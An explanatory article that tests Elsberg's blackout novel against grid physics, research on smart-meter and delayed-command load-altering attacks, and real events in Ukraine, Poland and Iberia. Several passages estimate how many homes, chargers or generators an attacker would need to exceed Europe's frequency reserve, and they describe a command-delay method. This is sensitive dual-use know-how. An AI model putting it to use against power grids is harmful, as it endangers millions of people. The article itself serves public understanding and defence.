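Grid operators keep some generating capacity in reserve to absorb sudden imbalances. In continental Europe they traditionally sized this reserve for an imbalance of 3,000 megawatts in either direction, according to the Italian energy regulator, ARERA (2025). That is about the output of two of the largest nuclear reactors. In January 2025 regulators approved a probabilistic method to replace the fixed figure, according to *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*, part of the rulebook of ENTSO-E, the European grid operators' association. Operators must still hold at least 3,000 megawatts, and they raised the amount to 3,450 for 2026, according to *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues, 2026).

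The fast reserve typically acts within 30 seconds and stops the frequency from drifting further, according to ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026). A slower reserve then brings the frequency back to 50 hertz, which frees the fast one for the next disturbance. In 2025 the frequency stayed within 0.05 hertz of its target about 97 per cent of the time.

The number of homes an attacker would have to disconnect equals the imbalance divided by the power an average home is drawing at the time. A household that consumes 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year draws 0.4 kilowatts on average and might draw 1 kilowatt on a winter evening.

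| Sudden loss of consumption | Homes at 0.4 kW | Homes at 1 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 MW (traditional reserve) | 7.5 million | 3 million |
| 3,450 MW (reserve for 2026) | 8.6 million | 3.5 million |
| 6,900 MW (low estimate for a 1 hertz deviation) | 17.3 million | 6.9 million |
| 12,075 MW (high estimate for a 1 hertz deviation) | 30.2 million | 12.1 million |

The last two rows use a result by Dabrowski and colleagues, which Stoll and colleagues apply to the 2026 reserve. Dabrowski's team calculated that an attacker would have to control between 2 and 3.5 times the reserve to lower the frequency by one hertz to 49 hertz, the point at which automatic equipment starts cutting off consumers. The multiple depends on how much power the continent is using. Stoll and colleagues warn that these multiples come from older grid conditions and are only indicative.

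Italy has enough meters for any of these rows. The utility Enel had installed more than 30 million by the time Elsberg wrote his novel, and at 0.4 kilowatts per home, switching them all off would cut demand by about 12,000 megawatts. Elsberg sets the attack on a Friday evening in February, which makes it easier because each home is using more power. But the attackers would need to reach a large share of the meters and cut off the homes within seconds of one another.

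Exceeding the reserve does not by itself bring down the grid. The frequency continues to rise, but European rules require generators to reduce output automatically once the frequency passes a threshold between 50.2 and 50.5 hertz. Many electric motors also run slightly faster and use a little more power. If these responses are too weak, protective equipment disconnects power stations, which removes some of the surplus. When the continental grid split during the 2006 disturbance, its north-eastern part had a surplus of about 10,000 megawatts and reached a frequency of roughly 51.4 hertz without collapsing.

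The danger is that the frequency changes too fast for an orderly response. On the figures used earlier for a large grid, losing 3,000 megawatts of consumption raises the frequency by 0.05 hertz per second, and losing 12,000 megawatts raises it by 0.2 hertz per second. If nothing counteracted it, the larger loss would raise the frequency by 1 hertz in five seconds, well before the fast reserve was fully active. Too many power stations might then disconnect at once and turn the surplus into a shortage.

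### What researchers have found about load-altering attacks

*Remote control of smart meters*, by Costache, Tudor and colleagues, described an attack much like Elsberg's at about the time he was writing. In their scenario, an attacker disconnects households in several large cities, and the operators respond by reducing generation. The attacker then reconnects everyone, and the reduction, though correct when it was made, makes the sudden rise in demand harder to meet. Elsberg's engineers at Ybbs-Persenbeug likewise make matters worse when they react properly to false readings.

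The team, from Chalmers University in Sweden, thought this could cause a complete blackout and that recovery would take from several hours to a few days. They simulated only a much smaller attack, on the voltage in a single neighbourhood that generates its own power, and they assumed that the attacker already controlled the meters. *Threat analysis and adversarial model for Smart Grids* (2024) criticises simulation models for neglecting what attackers can do and what they want. This gap matters here because controlling ten million meters is far harder than controlling ten.

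Researchers at Oregon State University have since warned that an attacker could destabilise the grid by rapidly and repeatedly switching loads while monitoring it, Halfacree reports in *A Load-Oscillating Attack from Compromised Smart Meters Could Cause a Blackout*. Such an attack relies on timing as well as size, so counting homes alone could underestimate the risk.

Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick made the main counterargument in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019). They simulated increasingly strong attacks through internet-connected appliances on a model of a large North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes. Protective equipment split the grid into parts and cut off some consumers, which prevented a total blackout. Disconnecting people on purpose keeps power stations running and gives operators a live grid to rebuild from.

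Their result depends on the protection working as designed, and real equipment sometimes does not. It also applies to a particular grid, and grids differ in how close they run to their limits. *Assessing a potential cyberattack on the Italian electric system* (2015) describes a plausible attack that could cause a blackout only when the Italian grid was already weak in particular ways. The estimated damage was €35 million to €46 million, about one per cent of Italy's daily economic output. That implies a short or local outage, far smaller than a two-week blackout across the continent.

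### Meters with an off switch, and Germany's alternative

Many smart meters have a remote switch that utilities use to disconnect customers, such as those who have not paid, without sending anyone to the house. Costache and colleagues cite a warning by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria that misusing this switch could be much simpler than physically destroying a power station, the traditional way to cause a large blackout.

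Germany's standard smart meters have no switch that can disconnect a home, so the command Manzano finds in Milan would have no direct equivalent there. A separate gateway, which the Federal Office for Information Security has to certify, passes encrypted commands to particular devices, such as solar panels, heat pumps and car chargers. When a local grid is overloaded, its operator can limit the power that larger devices draw but generally has to leave them at least 4.2 kilowatts, while the lights and the refrigerator stay on.

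This protects the household better than it protects the grid, because the devices draw so much power. Limiting an 11-kilowatt car charger to 4.2 kilowatts cuts consumption by 6.8 kilowatts, as much as disconnecting 17 average homes.

Stoll and colleagues studied what an attacker could do without being able to read or change the encrypted commands. They found that an attacker with the right position in the network and enough background knowledge could delay a genuine command by up to about 48 hours. In the laboratory, they tested two communication protocols three times each, and the device executed the late command every time. A command that would have helped the grid when it was sent might harm it two days later, and an attacker who released many delayed commands at once could cause a sudden jump in supply or demand.

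They calculate that about 507,000 chargers would match the 2026 reserve, and that between 1 million and 1.8 million would cause a deviation of 1 hertz. They estimate that Germany had about 1.2 million home chargers in April 2026 that could be running at the same time, which is above the lower end of that range. They expect at least 17 million by 2045. An attack would need far fewer large generators, since about 2,000 of average size would equal the reserve if they were all at full output.

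These are worst-case numbers. The estimate for chargers assumes that 80 per cent of them run at once, a figure from a simulation of 150 chargers all responding to cheap electricity. The estimate for generators uses their maximum capacity, which wind and solar plants rarely reach. The attacker would also have to collect enough commands before a suitable moment arrived, without the missing commands causing a local failure that exposed the attack or reset the equipment. Stoll and colleagues conclude that there are enough devices, but that these conditions restrict an attack to a limited window. They do not estimate how often such a window would occur.

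There are also fairly simple remedies. Devices could check when commands were issued and reject old ones, and manufacturers could add this check to some existing systems without changing the underlying protocol. Elsberg's hidden disconnect code is harder to guard against, because the utility does not know that the function is active.

### Four real events

Events in Ukraine, Poland, and Spain and Portugal have each partly tested the novel's scenario. Attackers caused those in Ukraine and Poland, while technical and operating problems caused the Iberian blackout.

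| Event | Cause | People affected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 23 December 2015 | Attackers opened circuit breakers through the control systems of three regional utilities | About 225,000 customers | Up to about six hours |
| Ukraine, 17 December 2016 | Attackers switched off a transmission substation near Kyiv | Customers using about a fifth of the capital's electricity | A little over an hour |
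| Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | Rising voltage disconnected one generator after another | Well over 50 million people | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |
| Poland, 29 December 2025 | Attackers damaged control and communication equipment at energy sites | Nobody lost power | No outage |

#### The trigger

The Ukrainian attacks are the best evidence for Elsberg's second stage, in which attackers use a control system against its operators. In 2015, staff at one utility watched attackers move the cursor on their screens and open circuit breakers. The attackers also flooded a call centre so that customers could not report the outage. But both attacks went through the utilities' control rooms, not household meters.

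An attack in Poland came closer to the idea of hitting many small sites at once. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported in January 2026 that the attackers had struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a power plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and the plant kept supplying heat. Sabotaging the equipment that controls a generator is evidently easier than causing a blackout.

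The Spanish grid failed without an attack, but its failure exposes a weakness in the calculation of homes and megawatts. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists the first three large losses of generation second by second. They add up to about 2,000 megawatts, which the European reserve should have covered easily. The problem was the voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines. Operators have to keep it within limits separately from the frequency.

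Long transmission lines raise the voltage when they carry little power. Power stations can lower it by absorbing what engineers call reactive power, so losing a station doing this makes the voltage rise. If it rises too far, other generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the voltage goes up again. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected. Many of its renewable plants did not respond to changes in voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Operators also had to connect by hand some of the equipment that lowers the voltage, and they ran out of time.

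The automatic defence plan cut off consumers as the frequency fell, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Disconnecting consumers lightens the load on the lines and can raise the voltage further. Elsberg's attackers also disconnect consumers, so switching off several million homes could cause voltage problems before it exhausted the frequency reserve, especially where the lines were already lightly loaded.

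#### The spread

The Iberian grid collapsed at about the speed Elsberg imagined. At 12:32:57 a group of generators in Granada disconnected. A second group, in Badajoz, disconnected 19 seconds later, followed within another second by plants in five provinces. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of the continent, and two seconds later all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The sequence took 24 seconds, too little time for control room operators to discuss a response.

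The blackout in Spain and Portugal stopped near the French border. Apart from a short disruption in a small area of south-west France, the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The disconnection from the rest of the grid left the two countries without outside help, but it also protected their neighbours. In the novel, by contrast, Iberia is the one large part of the continental grid that stays on.

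The Iberian peninsula has only a few connections to France, which makes a failure there easier to contain. Germany and its neighbours have many more connections, and in 2006 a local mistake there split the continent's grid into three. Even so, neither the Iberian failure nor the 2006 split supports the idea that a collapse in one country will spread to nearly every other. In Ukraine, the outages did not spread beyond the equipment the attackers switched off. Elsberg's blackout is more believable if his attackers strike many countries directly, as the separate failure in Sweden suggests they do.

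#### The two weeks

None of the four events lasted nearly as long as the blackout in the novel. In 2015 the Ukrainian utilities sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, but their control systems remained impaired long after the lights were back on. A utility with fewer trained staff, or with equipment that nobody could operate manually, would have had more trouble restoring power.

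The security analyst Joe Slowik argued in 2019 that the attackers who caused the short outage of 2016 had also tried to disable protective equipment so that restoring the power would damage the substation, but had made mistakes. If he is right, real attackers have already attempted something like Elsberg's sabotage of the restart, although at a single site.

After an almost total collapse, Spain and Portugal used hydroelectric plants for the black start of their grids, as Balkan Green Energy News reports in *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss*. Work began at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse. Operators had restored the Portuguese transmission grid by 00:22 and the Spanish one by 04:00. The investigators found that thorough plans, fallback strategies and the commitment of everyone involved made this possible, according to pv Europe's *Expert report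 identifies causes of Iberian blackout*. The operators also had undamaged plants and, in Spain's case, neighbours whose grids were still working.

### What could make an outage last

German civil protection experts judged in 2024 that a long power cut over a wide area was unlikely. Events since then have been consistent with that judgment. The Iberian blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years, but it had ended by the next morning.

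That recovery still looks less secure than the restoration times suggest. Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, warned in October 2026 that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process. The regulator wants the grid operator to exercise more control over the power stations that restart the system, as González reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (2026). ENTSO-E also recommends improving black start capability, testing and communication. A plan that works on a mild April day might work less well in February, when people would switch their heaters back on at the same time.

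Physical damage could make an outage last much longer. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace, because manufacturers build many to order and few utilities keep enough spares. Elsberg's attackers eventually destroy switchgear and lines too, but they would have to do this in many places, because a grid can usually route power around one or two damaged sites.

Corrupted control software might have a similar effect if it were in many plants and nobody could trust the instruments. Engineers would have to find the fault, then write and test a fix before restarting the plants, while the batteries in their telephone network ran down. Operators could run some plants by hand in the meantime, as the Ukrainians did, but they would need people who still knew how to do it.
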